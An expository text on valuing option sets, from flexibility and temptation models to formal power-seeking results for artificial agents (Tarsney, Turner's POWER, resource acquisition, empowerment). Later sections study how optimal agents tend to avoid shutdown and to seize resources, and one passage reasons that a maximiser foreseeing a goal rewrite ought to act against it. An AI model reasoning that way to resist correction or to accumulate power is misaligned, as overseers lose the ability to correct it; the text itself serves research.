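Economists call this way of ranking menus *indirect utility*. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, shows that it is the only ranking that meets four conditions. First, adding an option never makes a menu worse. Second, menus with one option rank in the same order as the options themselves. Third, if one menu is at least as good as another, it remains so when both gain the same new option. Fourth, if a menu is at least as good as each of two others, it is at least as good as the two combined. The fourth condition is the most doubtful, because it implies that an agent gains nothing by merging two equally good menus.

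### Not knowing what one will want

Suppose the baker can put down deposits to reserve the shop unit next door, a weekend pitch at the market, or both. In two years she will want either to expand the business or to have more free time, and she thinks these equally likely. The unit will be worth 10 to her if she wants to expand and 0 otherwise. The pitch would let her close on weekdays, so it will be worth 10 if she wants free time and 0 otherwise.

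- unit only: ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5
- pitch only: ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5
- both: ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10

The baker should be willing to give up as much as 5 in utility to reserve both options instead of one, although she will use only one. The best-member rule would value the menu with both at 5, because it values each option by the utility she expects from it today. The earlier sections made the same kind of comparison for an agent that waits to learn about the world before acting, whereas the baker is waiting to learn what she will want.

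The economist Tjalling Koopmans took up this subject early on. Koopmans (1962), in *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, a discussion paper that became a book chapter in 1964, was a forerunner of the standard model, which comes from Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. Kreps considers an agent that can rank all its menus consistently and imposes two axioms:

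1. A menu is at least as good as any menu it contains.
2. If adding the options in B to A brings no improvement, then adding them to a menu that contains A and some further options C brings none either.

He proves that such an agent ranks menus as if it were using the formula

V(A) = Σ over s of [max over a in A of U(a, s)],

where each s is a taste it might have later and U(a, s) is the utility of option a given that taste, already weighted by how likely the taste is. In the baker's case, U is 5 for the unit if she wants to expand, 5 for the pitch if she wants free time, and 0 otherwise.

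The formula satisfies the second axiom because, if adding B to A brings no improvement, A must already contain something at least as good as anything in B for every possible taste. That remains true after the agent adds C, so adding B still brings no improvement. The reverse doesn't hold. The market pitch is valuable to a baker who has reserved only the unit, but worthless if she also has a third option that suits her better whenever she wants free time.

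The "as if" is needed because a ranking of menus doesn't reveal what the agent believes. A 50% chance of a taste that makes the unit worth 10 contributes as much to the formula as a 25% chance of one that makes it worth 20. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended the model to menus of lotteries, and in their version the set of possible future tastes is essentially unique. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, also look at what the agent then chooses from its menu. If the baker correctly anticipates her later choices, the two kinds of evidence together determine both the probabilities and the utilities.

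An agent can sometimes rank menus without any probabilities. Foster gives the example of Kamala, who on some nights wants films with a lot of dancing and few fights, and on other nights wants the opposite. She has four films, w, x, y and z, which she ranks in that order in a dancing mood and in reverse order in a fighting mood. If she doesn't know what mood she will be in, she can't rank any film above another. But she can rank the pair w and z above the pair x and y, because the first pair contains her favourite film whichever mood she is in.

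### Counting options

Economists have also tried to value menus without asking what the agent would do with them. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, wanted to rank menus by how much freedom they offer, and according to Foster their main concern was the value of freedom for its own sake. They proposed three axioms:

- All menus with only one option offer the same amount of freedom.
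- A menu with two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- If two menus both gain the same new option, or both lose an option they share, their ranking stays the same.

Pattanaik and Xu proved that anyone who accepts all three axioms must rank menus only by the number of options in them. Suppose there are four options, a, b, c and d. The first axiom implies that {b} and {c} offer equal freedom, so by the third, {a, b} and {a, c} do too. Likewise, {a} and {d} are equal, so {a, c} and {d, c} are equal. All menus with two options therefore offer the same freedom. The second axiom implies that {a, b} offers more freedom than {a}, so by the third, {a, b, c} offers more than {a, c}. Repeating these steps extends the result to menus of any size.

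The obvious objection to counting options is that a trivial addition counts as much as a valuable one. By this measure, a baker who can refit her shop in white or cream has more freedom than one whose only option is to buy the building she has always wanted. The count also depends on how finely someone describes the options, which the axioms don't specify.

Foster traces the problem to the first axiom. He weakens the second so that an extra option may leave freedom unchanged, and the third so that it covers adding options but not removing them. Menus can then be ranked only by counting their options, by counting them up to some maximum, or by treating all menus as equal. None of these rankings depends on how good the options are. That may be the best anyone can do without information about quality, but a maximiser knows its own utility function.

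A maximiser would also reject the third axiom. Suppes, in *Maximizing Freedom of Decision*, points out that ranking menus by their highest expected utility violates it. The baker prefers a menu containing only the refit to one containing only the kiosk. If both menus gain the option of buying the building, she becomes indifferent, because she would choose it from either.

Mixing the two approaches can give odd results. Foster scores a menu's best member by the number of possible options it equals or beats, then averages that score with the number of options in the menu. Suppose menu A has 3 options and its best member scores 7, while menu B has 4 options and its best member scores 5. A ranks higher, with an average of 5 to B's 4.5. But if both menus gain an option that scores 8, B ranks higher, with 6.5 to A's 6. Both agents can now choose the same best option, and B ranks higher because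 it has one more option, which its agent has even less reason to use than before.

Someone may still care about having had a choice. Foster imagines a graduate, Jill, who becomes a civil engineer, and compares a society that offered her many careers with one that offered her only engineering. If the difference matters to Jill, "becoming an engineer when I could have been a teacher" and "becoming an engineer because nothing else was open to me" are different outcomes for her. Her utility function can give them different numbers, and each menu is then still worth as much as its best member.

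According to Foster, uncertainty about tastes can also lead back to counting options if every possible ranking of the options is equally likely to be the agent's own. Most agents know enough about their own tastes that this condition does not hold.

### When a larger menu is worse

People often avoid having more options, and this isn't always a mistake. In each of the following cases, one of the assumptions behind V(B) ≥ V(A) is false.

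Comparing options takes effort. Lu, Chen and Chang (2005), in *Are More Alternatives Better for Decision-Makers?*, model an agent that can't tell its options apart until it evaluates them. It picks some at random, evaluates them and takes the best of those. Each evaluation subtracts 5 from the value it ends up with. The kth best option on the menu has a value of 1,000 − k², so the best is worth 999 and the next best 996.

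| Options on the menu | Options worth evaluating | Expected value after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 or 6 | 956.5 |
| 25 | 7 | 948.75 |
| 30 | 8 | 941.4 |

The larger menus contain all the values in the smaller ones. The extra options are all worse than the original 20, and they make it harder to find a good one. In another simulation, Lu and colleagues add a single option to the 20. The expected value rises to about 961 if the new option is the best, and falls to about 955 if it is middling or the worst.

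Added options can make the agent worse off if we drop the assumption that it can find its best option without effort or expense, but only if it also can't tell the new options from the old. If the baker has a shortlist of 20 lenders and a friend emails her ten more names, she can ignore them. She is worse off only if someone mixes them into her list.

Temptation can make a larger menu worse even when the agent knows exactly which option is best. In Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, a woman chooses in the morning where to have lunch. She would rather eat a vegetarian dish than a hamburger, but she knows that at lunchtime she will crave the hamburger. Gul and Pesendorfer value a menu at

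U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y),

where u measures how good an option is when there is nothing to tempt her away from it, and v measures how tempting it is. At lunchtime she chooses whatever has the highest u + v. The *cost of self-control* is the difference in v between the most tempting option on the menu and the one she chooses.

Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4. The table shows the value of each menu when the craving for the hamburger is mild (v = 3) and when it is strong (v = 8).

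| Menu | Mild craving | Strong craving |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian dish only | 10 | 10 |
| Hamburger only | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 7 | 4 |

With a mild craving, she chooses the vegetarian dish from the larger menu, but resisting the hamburger lowers her utility by 3. With a strong craving, she gives in and is no better off than at a restaurant that serves only hamburgers. In both cases she should choose the vegetarian restaurant and be willing to pay something to do so.

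The axiom behind this result is *Set Betweenness*: if A is at least as good as B, then the combined menu is no better than A and no worse than B. An ordinary maximiser would be indifferent between A and the combined menu. An agent of the kind Kreps describes might prefer the combined menu to either. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that Set Betweenness can fail too. For example, if temptations accumulate, the combined menu could be worse than both A and B.

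Under temptation, the assumption that a* is worth as much in B as in A fails, because the vegetarian dish is less enjoyable with a hamburger in view. Gul and Pesendorfer contrast their model with an older approach that began with a 1955 paper by Robert Strotz. In that approach, a different assumption fails. The person's preferences change between the morning and lunchtime, so the agent can't be assumed to choose by the utility function it has now.

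A maximiser that foresees a rewrite of its goals is in the position Strotz describes. Suppose it now assigns 1 to the building and 0.3 to the refit, but knows that it will soon prefer the refit. A menu with only the building is worth 1 by its present utility function, while a menu with both is worth 0.3, because its later self will choose the refit. It should therefore give up the refit in advance if it can do so with little sacrifice. Kreps's agent would value having the refit available, because it cares about satisfying whatever tastes it turns out to have. Kreps's model seems right for someone who is still finding out what she wants, but not for someone who expects to be talked out of her goals.

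Other people may also react to a wider menu. Suppose the baker opens a shop in a village that can support only one bakery, and a rival then decides whether to open there too. A bakery that is alone in the village gains 10, two bakeries lose 2 each, and one that stays out or withdraws gets 0. If the baker can withdraw, she will do so when the rival arrives, because 0 is better than −2. The rival knows this and opens, so she ends up with 0. If she has instead signed a lease she can't get out of, the rival stays away and she gets 10, so being able to withdraw leaves her 10 worse off.

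In this case, too, a* is worth less in the larger menu. Staying in the village is worth 10 when it is her only option and −2 when she could leave, because the rival behaves differently. The extra option can harm her only if the rival knows about it. If her lease contains an exit clause that nobody else has read, she still gets 10 from staying and can leave if she needs to.

Finally, someone or something other than the agent may choose from the menu. Foster considers a person who picks a menu from which a mortal enemy then picks an option. The menu is worth only as much as its worst option, so adding options can never help. If the option is picked at random, the menu is worth the average of its options, and adding one below that average lowers its value. Even an agent that normally gets what it chooses may sometimes slip. Foster credits the economist Walter Bossert with raising this possibility.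 If an agent's menu is worth 40 and it gains an option with a utility of −1,000 that it will select by accident 1% of the time, the menu's value falls to 0.99 × 40 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 29.6. It is therefore sensible to keep some options out of reach, even if the agent would never deliberately choose them.

### Options the agent cannot yet describe

All of these models start with a complete list of possible options and specify which ones the agent can choose. They work well for the building, which the baker knows about and can't afford. But while catering, she may come across an option she has never thought of, and the models can't add it to the menu.

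Kreps reinterpreted his own model in 1992 to deal with part of this problem. Someone who suspects that unforeseen things will happen may give something up to keep her options open without being able to say why, and an observer can describe her as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. Nehring's *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework* (1999) likewise treats implicit uncertainty about future preferences as reflecting the agent's expectation that unforeseen contingencies will arise. This helps with unforeseen reasons for wanting a familiar option, but not with unfamiliar options, since the menus still contain only items that the modeller has listed.

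An agent can also completely overlook some of the tastes it will have when it chooses, and Ahn and Sarver characterise such agents. If the baker refuses to pay anything to reserve the market pitch, but would choose it half the time when it is available, an observer who sees both decisions can tell that she overlooked a taste that leads her to choose it.

Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø dealt more directly with discovery in a 2013 paper on what they call *reverse Bayesianism*. They define a possible state of the world by which outcome each act would lead to, so two acts and two outcomes give 2² = 4 states. If the agent discovers a third outcome, there are 3² = 9 states. If it discovers a third act instead, there are 2³ = 8, because each original state splits in two.

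Karni and Vierø's rule is that when an agent discovers new states, it should keep the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged. Ordinary Bayesian updating likewise preserves the ratios among the states that remain after the agent rules some out.

Suppose the baker thinks that the catering plan has a 40% chance of getting her the loan and a 60% chance of getting her nothing. It is then worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, the same as the refit. She now learns that banks sometimes offer to buy a building jointly with a tenant, which she had never heard of, and she gives this outcome a probability of 10% and a utility of 0.8. By Karni and Vierø's rule, the other probabilities become 36% and 54%, which are still in the ratio of two to three. After subtracting the 0.1 for the two years of catering, the plan is worth

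0.36 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.54 × (−0.1) = 0.34,

and the baker should now prefer it to the refit.

If she instead discovers an act, such as applying to a credit union, each old possibility divides according to whether the credit union would lend to her. The 40% might split into 30% and 10%, and the 60% into 20% and 40%. The rule requires the totals to keep their old ratio, but it doesn't determine how each possibility should split, or whether the joint purchase should get 10% or 2%, so the agent has to find those numbers some other way.

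The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that rational agents need not always keep the old ratios, because becoming aware of a new possibility may change how likely the familiar ones seem. Suppose the baker realises that the bank might ignore income from temporary work. She should then lower the probability she gives to getting the loan relative to getting nothing, even though both outcomes were on her original list.

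Karni and Vierø's rule applies after a discovery, but the baker has to decide on the catering beforehand. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson discuss how an agent might plan for discoveries. Each discovery is a surprise, but people seem to learn which kinds of situation tend to produce them. The baker may know from experience, for example, that people who cater many events meet customers, suppliers and investors, and that these meetings often lead to something unexpected.

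She could represent this with a catch-all outcome, "something I haven't thought of". Suppose she puts her chance of getting the loan at only 35%, which makes the catering plan worth 0.25, less than the refit. If she sets aside a 10% chance for the catch-all and gives it an average utility of 0.9, the plan is worth 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.305, slightly more than the refit. With an average utility of 0.5, it is worth 0.265, and she should refit. She also has to allow for bad surprises and for unexpected results of refitting the shop. Only the difference between the two plans should affect her choice, and that difference is hard to estimate. Catch-alls are probably most useful when the options differ greatly in how much new experience they bring.

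An agent may also have too many options to evaluate, even if it could in principle describe each one. Heylighen (2026) makes this objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* to the idea that a maximiser would pursue very broad aims such as acquiring resources or removing every obstacle to its goal. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences to consider, and outside chess there is no fixed list of moves.

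Heylighen argues that trying to remove all obstacles makes the problem worse. The agent would have to list everything that could go wrong, from rust and termites to sunspots, then find the best defence against each in every circumstance. It would also have to check how the defences interact. Replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but increases the risk of rust, and replacing metal with concrete risks concrete rot. He concludes that no agent could do this, however intelligent, and that faster computers would not help.

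Heylighen is right that no agent could calculate V exactly for a menu like this. But an agent can know that a larger menu is at least as good without knowing its value, since the proof holds whatever the menus contain. It does need some estimate of the value to decide how much to give up for the larger menu. Chess programs choose good moves by using rules of thumb to judge positions a few moves ahead, without examining all 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. Heylighen discusses such rules and objects that they tend to work only for particular kinds of problem.

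His objection is most convincing against an agent that insists on removing every obstacle before it does anything else. An agent can instead remove the obstacle it currently faces, as the baker does when she works on her credit record. Being unable to list every obstacle is also a reason to hold some general-purpose resource. If the baker keeps $5,000 in reserve, she can spend it on termites, rust or a broken oven without having to predict which it will be.

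## Comparing sets of options without knowing the goal

An outsider can tell that the baker is better placed with $5,000 in reserve than without it, even if he doesn't know what she wants to buy. But he can't value her set of options by the best one, because he doesn't know which she would think best. He could count the options instead, but then he would be ignoring how good they are.

Researchers studying artificial agents have looked for better comparisons, because people may have to deal with such agents without knowing their goals. Some ask how often one position would suit an agent better than another, across all the utility functions it might have. Others ignore utility and measure how much the agent's actions affect what happens.

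### The lotteries that a position offers

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) places an agent in a *decision tree*. At some points the agent chooses a branch, and at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in a final outcome. A *strategy* specifies what the agent will do wherever it has a choice. Each strategy fixes the probability of every final outcome, so it corresponds to a lottery. A position in the tree therefore offers a set of lotteries, one for each strategy the agent could follow from there.

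Suppose the possible outcomes are a, b and c, and the agent can have a or b for certain. It can also choose between them by tossing a coin with any weighting, so its set of options contains every mixture of a and b. If we draw the lotteries over the three outcomes as a triangle with the certain outcomes at its corners, this set is the side that joins a to b.

Tarsney's agent is a maximiser, so it values a position by the best lottery on offer there. The observer knows the tree but not the utility function. Tarsney represents this ignorance with a random utility function, which assigns each outcome a number between 0 and 1. He puts three conditions on the probabilities:

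- They are *symmetric*. Swapping utilities between outcomes makes a utility function neither more nor less likely, so the observer doesn't expect the agent to favour any particular outcome.
- They are *regular*. Every region of the space of utility functions, however small, has some positive probability, so the observer rules out no kind of goal in advance.
- They are *almost surely non-uniform*. The agent has no chance of valuing all outcomes equally, since it would then have no goals at all.

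He assumes nothing else, so the utilities of different outcomes need not be independent, for example. A *random agent* maximises a random utility function of this kind and picks at random between equally good options.

### Four ways of having more

Tarsney defines four senses in which a position X can give an agent more power than a position Y. The table shows what each sense implies about a random agent that has to choose between X and Y.

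| Ordering | X ranks above Y when | The random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery in Y, and others | is more likely to choose X |
| Interiority | all of Y lies strictly inside X, away from its edges | is certain to choose X |
| Inclusion after relabelling | X offers a copy of Y with the outcomes swapped round, and other lotteries | is at least as likely to choose X |
| Interiority after relabelling | such a copy of Y lies strictly inside X | is more likely to choose X |

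Suppose Y offers only a, while X offers a choice between a and b. An agent that prefers b chooses X. An agent that prefers a can get it in either position, so it picks between X and Y at random. If the agent is equally likely to prefer a or b, and is never indifferent between them, it chooses X with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

The general proof for inclusion has the same two parts. As in the simplest model of menus, the agent can't lose by having the larger set, X. It may also gain, because for any lottery in X but not in Y, some utility function ranks that lottery above everything in Y. In the triangle, lotteries with the same expected utility lie on a straight line, and we can always draw a line with the extra lottery on one side and all of Y on the other. Utility functions close to the one that gives this line also rank the extra lottery above everything in Y, so by regularity there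 is a positive chance that the agent has one of them.

To illustrate interiority, suppose Y offers only an equal chance of a, b and c, while X also lets the agent move up to 0.1 of probability from any outcome to any other. Unless the agent is indifferent between all three outcomes, it gains by moving probability from its worst outcome to its best. It therefore chooses X, and would do so even at some risk of getting its worst outcome. For example, an agent with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 values Y at 0.5 and X at 0.6, so it would still choose X if that risk were below one in six.

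Tarsney argues that these first two orderings cover several means that are useful for many goals. An agent that survives can usually bring about whatever would have happened after its destruction by doing nothing. Free information can't shrink the set of lotteries, by the reasoning behind Good's theorem. Money or energy may expand the set in every direction, although Tarsney admits that this requires much idealisation.

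Few real choices fit either ordering exactly, because most involve trade-offs. If the baker takes on the catering, she gives up two years of free evenings, so neither of her two sets of options contains the other.

Relabelling makes more positions comparable. A choice between a and b offers as much as a choice between c and d, because the observer has no reason to expect the agent to like one pair better. If X contains a relabelled copy of Y, then by symmetry the random agent is equally likely to prefer Y or the copy. Adding lotteries to the copy can't make it worse, so the agent is at least as likely to choose X as Y.

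But it may not be any more likely, as Tarsney shows with a counterexample. An agent can go up or down, and if it goes down it has a further choice.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first option | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second option | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping a and b turns the lottery for going up into the first option for going down, so going down offers a copy of going up and one more lottery. But c has the same probability in every lottery, so the agent's choice depends only on whether it prefers a or b. An agent that prefers a goes up, and one that prefers b goes down and takes the second option. These preferences are equally likely, so the two branches are too. The extra lottery is useful only to agents that would have gone down without it.

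Interiority after relabelling avoids this problem. Suppose Y gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. X starts with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but lets the agent move 0.1 of probability from any outcome to any other. Agents that prefer a to b choose X. So do some agents that slightly prefer b, because moving the 0.1 benefits them more than starting with a higher chance of b. If the utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the agent chooses X with probability 7/12. An agent that cares mostly about b still chooses Y, so the observer can't be certain that the agent will choose X.

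### Positions that cannot be ranked

Many pairs of positions can't be ranked in any of the four senses. Tarsney proves that no ranking that covers every pair can guarantee that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position, so these gaps aren't a defect of his particular definitions.

His proof compares two kinds of control. Suppose there are four outcomes. In position X, the agent eliminates one outcome of its choice, and the other three each get a probability of 1/3. In position Y, it chooses one outcome to get a probability of 1/2, and the other three each get 1/6.

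| Agent | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. The random agent could be almost certain to be easy to please, or almost certain to be hard to please, and still meet all three conditions. So an observer who knows only that the conditions hold can't say which position the agent is more likely to choose.

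A numerical measure doesn't solve this. Tarsney considers taking every set of outcomes, finding the highest probability the agent can give to it, and averaging the results. In this example, both positions score 31/48. If the utilities are independent and uniform, a tie is correct, because the random agent is equally likely to choose either. But if nearly all agents are easy to please, nearly all of them will choose X, despite the equal scores.

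The ranking is clearer when one of the positions offers *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can have whatever it values most, so no position can be better. Near-absolute power is nearly as good. Suppose the agent's best outcome is worth 1 and its worst 0, and it can bring about any outcome it chooses with 95% probability. The position is then worth at least 0.95 to the agent, whatever its goals are, so the agent will choose it over any position worth less than 0.95 to it.

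Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world like ours. Where there are many rivals, even the most powerful agents can't get close to absolute power, and seeking power is risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet private life. An agent could also decide against pursuing near-absolute power if it required large sacrifices or if the agent had a very good alternative.

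An agent can have power in this sense without limiting anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would go along with anyone's suggestion. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power tends to limit another's.

### Averaging over possible rewards

An observer who assumes more about the agent's goals can assign a number to every position. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) does this for a *Markov decision process*, in which the agent chooses an action at each step and the probabilities of the next state depend only on that action and the present state.

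A *reward function* R gives each state a number. The agent maximises the expected value of

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …,

where s₀, s₁ and s₂ are the states it passes through. The *discount rate* γ is between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more patient the agent. Write V*(s) for the highest expected total that the agent can get from state s. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as

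POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over possible reward functions. They subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The fraction at the front converts the rest of the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose the rewards of different states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If the agent can never leave s, it gets R(s) at every step, so V*(s) = R(s)/(1 − γ). Subtracting R(s) leaves γR(s)/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives R(s). This averages 1/2, so the POWER of s is 1/2. If the agent can instead move from s to any of three end states and stay there, it picks the best of the three. The best of n uniform rewards averages n/(n + 1), so the POWER of s is 3/4.

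Limited access to a state also raises POWER, but by less than full access does. Suppose the agent can stay in s or visit a second state, but must return to s immediately after each visit. If the second state has the higher reward, a patient agent can collect that reward only half the time. The POWER of s is then close to 7/12, compared with 2/3 if the agent could stay in whichever state it preferred.

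### The symmetry argument

Suppose an agent is at a fork where one branch leads to a single end state and the other leads to a state where it can choose among three others. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, with no ties, each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best. A very patient agent therefore takes the second branch with probability 3/4. If the discount factor γ is 0, the agent considers only the reward in the next state, so it takes each branch with probability 1/2.

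Turner and colleagues show that the tendency doesn't depend on the rewards being independent. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. In 18 of these, the highest reward is on the branch with three end states, so that branch is the best choice.

The general theorem compares long-run options, such as staying in one state or going round a cycle of states. If two sets of these options do not overlap and the first contains a relabelled copy of the second, then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the first set as the second. The theorem concerns long-run average reward, so it applies to very patient agents.

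The comparison also depends on which long-run options could ever be uniquely best. An agent that alternates between two end states would get the average of their rewards, so it could always do at least as well by staying in the better one, and the option to alternate adds nothing.

Turner and colleagues apply the theorem to the video game Pac-Man, with its usual scoring removed. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in one final state. A player who survives can still reach thousands of others. For most rearrangements of any reward function over states, the best long-run plan therefore avoids being caught immediately. The same reasoning applies to an agent that someone can shut down, if shutdown is an end state. The result describes where agents tend to end up, not the route they take.

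"Most" here means most of the rearrangements, with each counted equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others in practice, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

A state's POWER also depends on the distribution of reward functions. If every reward function in the distribution rewards only being dead, the dead state has the highest possible POWER.

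### When the powerful state is out of the way

A state with more POWER isn't always the one that most agents should go to next. Turner explains this in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, after Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy noticed a problem with his earlier interpretation. Suppose you can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to a trade school that prepares you for a third career and still lets you go to college afterwards.

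Trade school leaves all three careers open, so it has more POWER than college (3/4 compared with 2/3). But if only the careers bring rewards and each is equally likely to be the best, going straight to college is best two times out of three, because trade school would delay you on the way to either college career. So an observer who looks for the state with the most options will predict trade school, while one who looks for the best choice under most goals will predict college.

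Turner had hoped to show that agents seek the states with the most power wherever they are. The example rules out such a simple theorem, because the best route depends on where the agent starts. The two predictions are more likely to agree at a fork where taking either branch permanently closes off the other.

POWER averages how well an agent could do across goals, while the chance of choosing a branch depends only on how often that branch is best. An option that is very valuable for a few goals can therefore raise POWER a lot without changing what most agents choose.

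### Agents that don't maximise

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the symmetry argument to agents that don't maximise. They require only that the agent be *retargetable*, meaning that changing some parameter, such as its utility function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. They give the example of a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6, chooses A if the number is 1 and chooses B otherwise. This rule doesn't maximise anything, but five of its six settings lead to B. A rule that always chooses A isn't retargetable.

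Satisficers are retargetable if they judge outcomes only by their utility. Suppose an agent at the fork chooses at random among the end states it considers good enough. If we rearrange the utilities in every possible way, it chooses each end state equally often, so it takes the branch with three of the four end states in 3/4 of cases. An agent that sought the worst outcome would take that branch just as often.

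Whether a random agent favours the larger branch depends on what it picks at random. An agent that picks an end state and then heads for it takes the larger branch 3/4 of the time, while one that picks a branch takes each half the time, however many end states lie beyond.

Agents may also be unable to find the options a state offers. Turner and colleagues point out that some choice of ticket would win you the lottery, but it seems wrong to say you have the power to win it. In their example, an agent has an enormous number of possible actions. On the left, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to one end state, another leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third.

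A perfectly informed agent has more options on the right. But an agent that has tried only a few actions will probably know of two end states on the left and one on the right, so the left gives it more power in practice.

To allow for this, Turner and colleagues replace the best possible policy in their definition with the best one the agent knows. An agent that starts out acting at random has a POWER of 1/2 when rewards are uniformly distributed. This rises to 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of the five end states, and to 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five. The agent has loosened a constraint on its knowledge without changing its environment.

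### Taking resources from a region

Resources are useful to an agent only if they let it do something it values. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this idea in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016) to work out when an agent will take resources from somewhere it doesn't care about.

The model divides the universe into *regions*. At each time step, the agent takes an action in every region. Some actions require resources, and some produce resources that the agent can use in other regions. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the final state of each region, so it places no value on resources for their own sake. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if it assigns the same utility to every state of that region.

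A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that returns, at every step, all the resources it uses and produces something extra at least once. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which gets 40 with 10 units and 100 with 16, can collect 6 units of timber from a wood without using up any resources.

- If it is indifferent to the wood, then at least one of its best plans includes taking something from it, even if the timber turns out to be useless. Taking it does no harm.
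- If the timber lets it do better elsewhere than it could without it, every best plan includes taking something. Here the timber is worth 60.
- If the agent does care about the wood, but the best and worst states of the wood differ by less than 60, every best plan still includes taking something.

The first result is weak, since the agent would do equally well by leaving useless timber alone. The other two predict what the agent will do, but only if the observer knows that the resources are useful to it. If the states of the wood differ by 70, the third result doesn't apply, and what the agent does depends on how much harm the felling does.

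Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a *Bit Universe*, in which each region is a string of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region that contains 0000 and is indifferent to a second four-bit region. If it left the second region alone, it could get only two 1s, because it would have to burn two of the 0s in the first region to change the other two. If it burns all four bits in the second region, it can change all four 0s into 1s.

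An agent can care about a region and still change it. In this universe, the agent leaves at most one 0 in any region where it wants 1s, because if two were left, it could burn one to change the other.

Some of this follows from generous assumptions about the resources and time that actions take. Benson-Tilsen and Soares informally describe a cheap lunch as an action that eventually returns the resources it uses, such as making solar panels, which takes energy at first and yields more later. Their formal definition is stricter, because every time step has to return what it uses. It covers the solar panels only if a single time step is long enough for them to return the energy used to make them. In the model, the agent also acts in every region at once, so cutting timber takes no time from its other work, and its actions can't fail by chance. The model therefore doesn't cover an expansion that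 uses 4 units and might fail.

### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed *empowerment*, a measure that uses neither utilities nor rewards. It is the *channel capacity* from an agent's actions to a later state. Channel capacity is how much information a channel, such as a telephone line, can carry. Here the agent's actions are the signal sent, and the later state is the signal received.

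Write p(a) for the probability of an action or sequence of actions a, and P(s | a) for the probability that it leads to state s. The *mutual information* between actions and states is

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) · P(s | a) · log₂[P(s | a) / P(s)],

where the sum runs over all actions and states, and P(s) is the overall probability of s. It measures, in bits, how much someone learns about the action by seeing the state. Empowerment is the highest value of I(A; S) over all possible choices of p(a).

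According to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), empowerment is zero if the agent's actions do nothing, and log₂N bits if it can reliably produce any of N distinguishable states. Four states give 2 bits, and eight give 3. Empowerment is lower when control is unreliable. A two-position switch gives 1 bit if it always works, but about 0.53 bits if it produces the wrong result one time in ten.

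The maximisation prevents duplicate actions from distorting the result. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent chose among them at random, the mutual information would be only about 0.08 bits, because it would hardly ever take the one different action. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because its actions have two distinct effects. The probabilities that achieve the maximum are used only to measure the agent's position, and needn't describe how it behaves.

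Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define the later state as what the agent's own sensors register, so an influence that the agent can't perceive doesn't count. If the baker's advertising brings customers to a shop in another town and she never hears about it, that effect adds nothing to her empowerment in this sense, although she might care about it a good deal.

The result also depends on how far ahead the observer looks. Turner and colleagues give a case in which empowerment differs between odd and even numbers of steps, so it never converges as the horizon gets longer. Similarly, an agent that can go from a hall into any of four rooms, but must return to the hall at the next step, has 2 bits of empowerment one step ahead and none two steps ahead. Measuring influence over the agent's whole path, instead of its position at one moment, avoids this problem.

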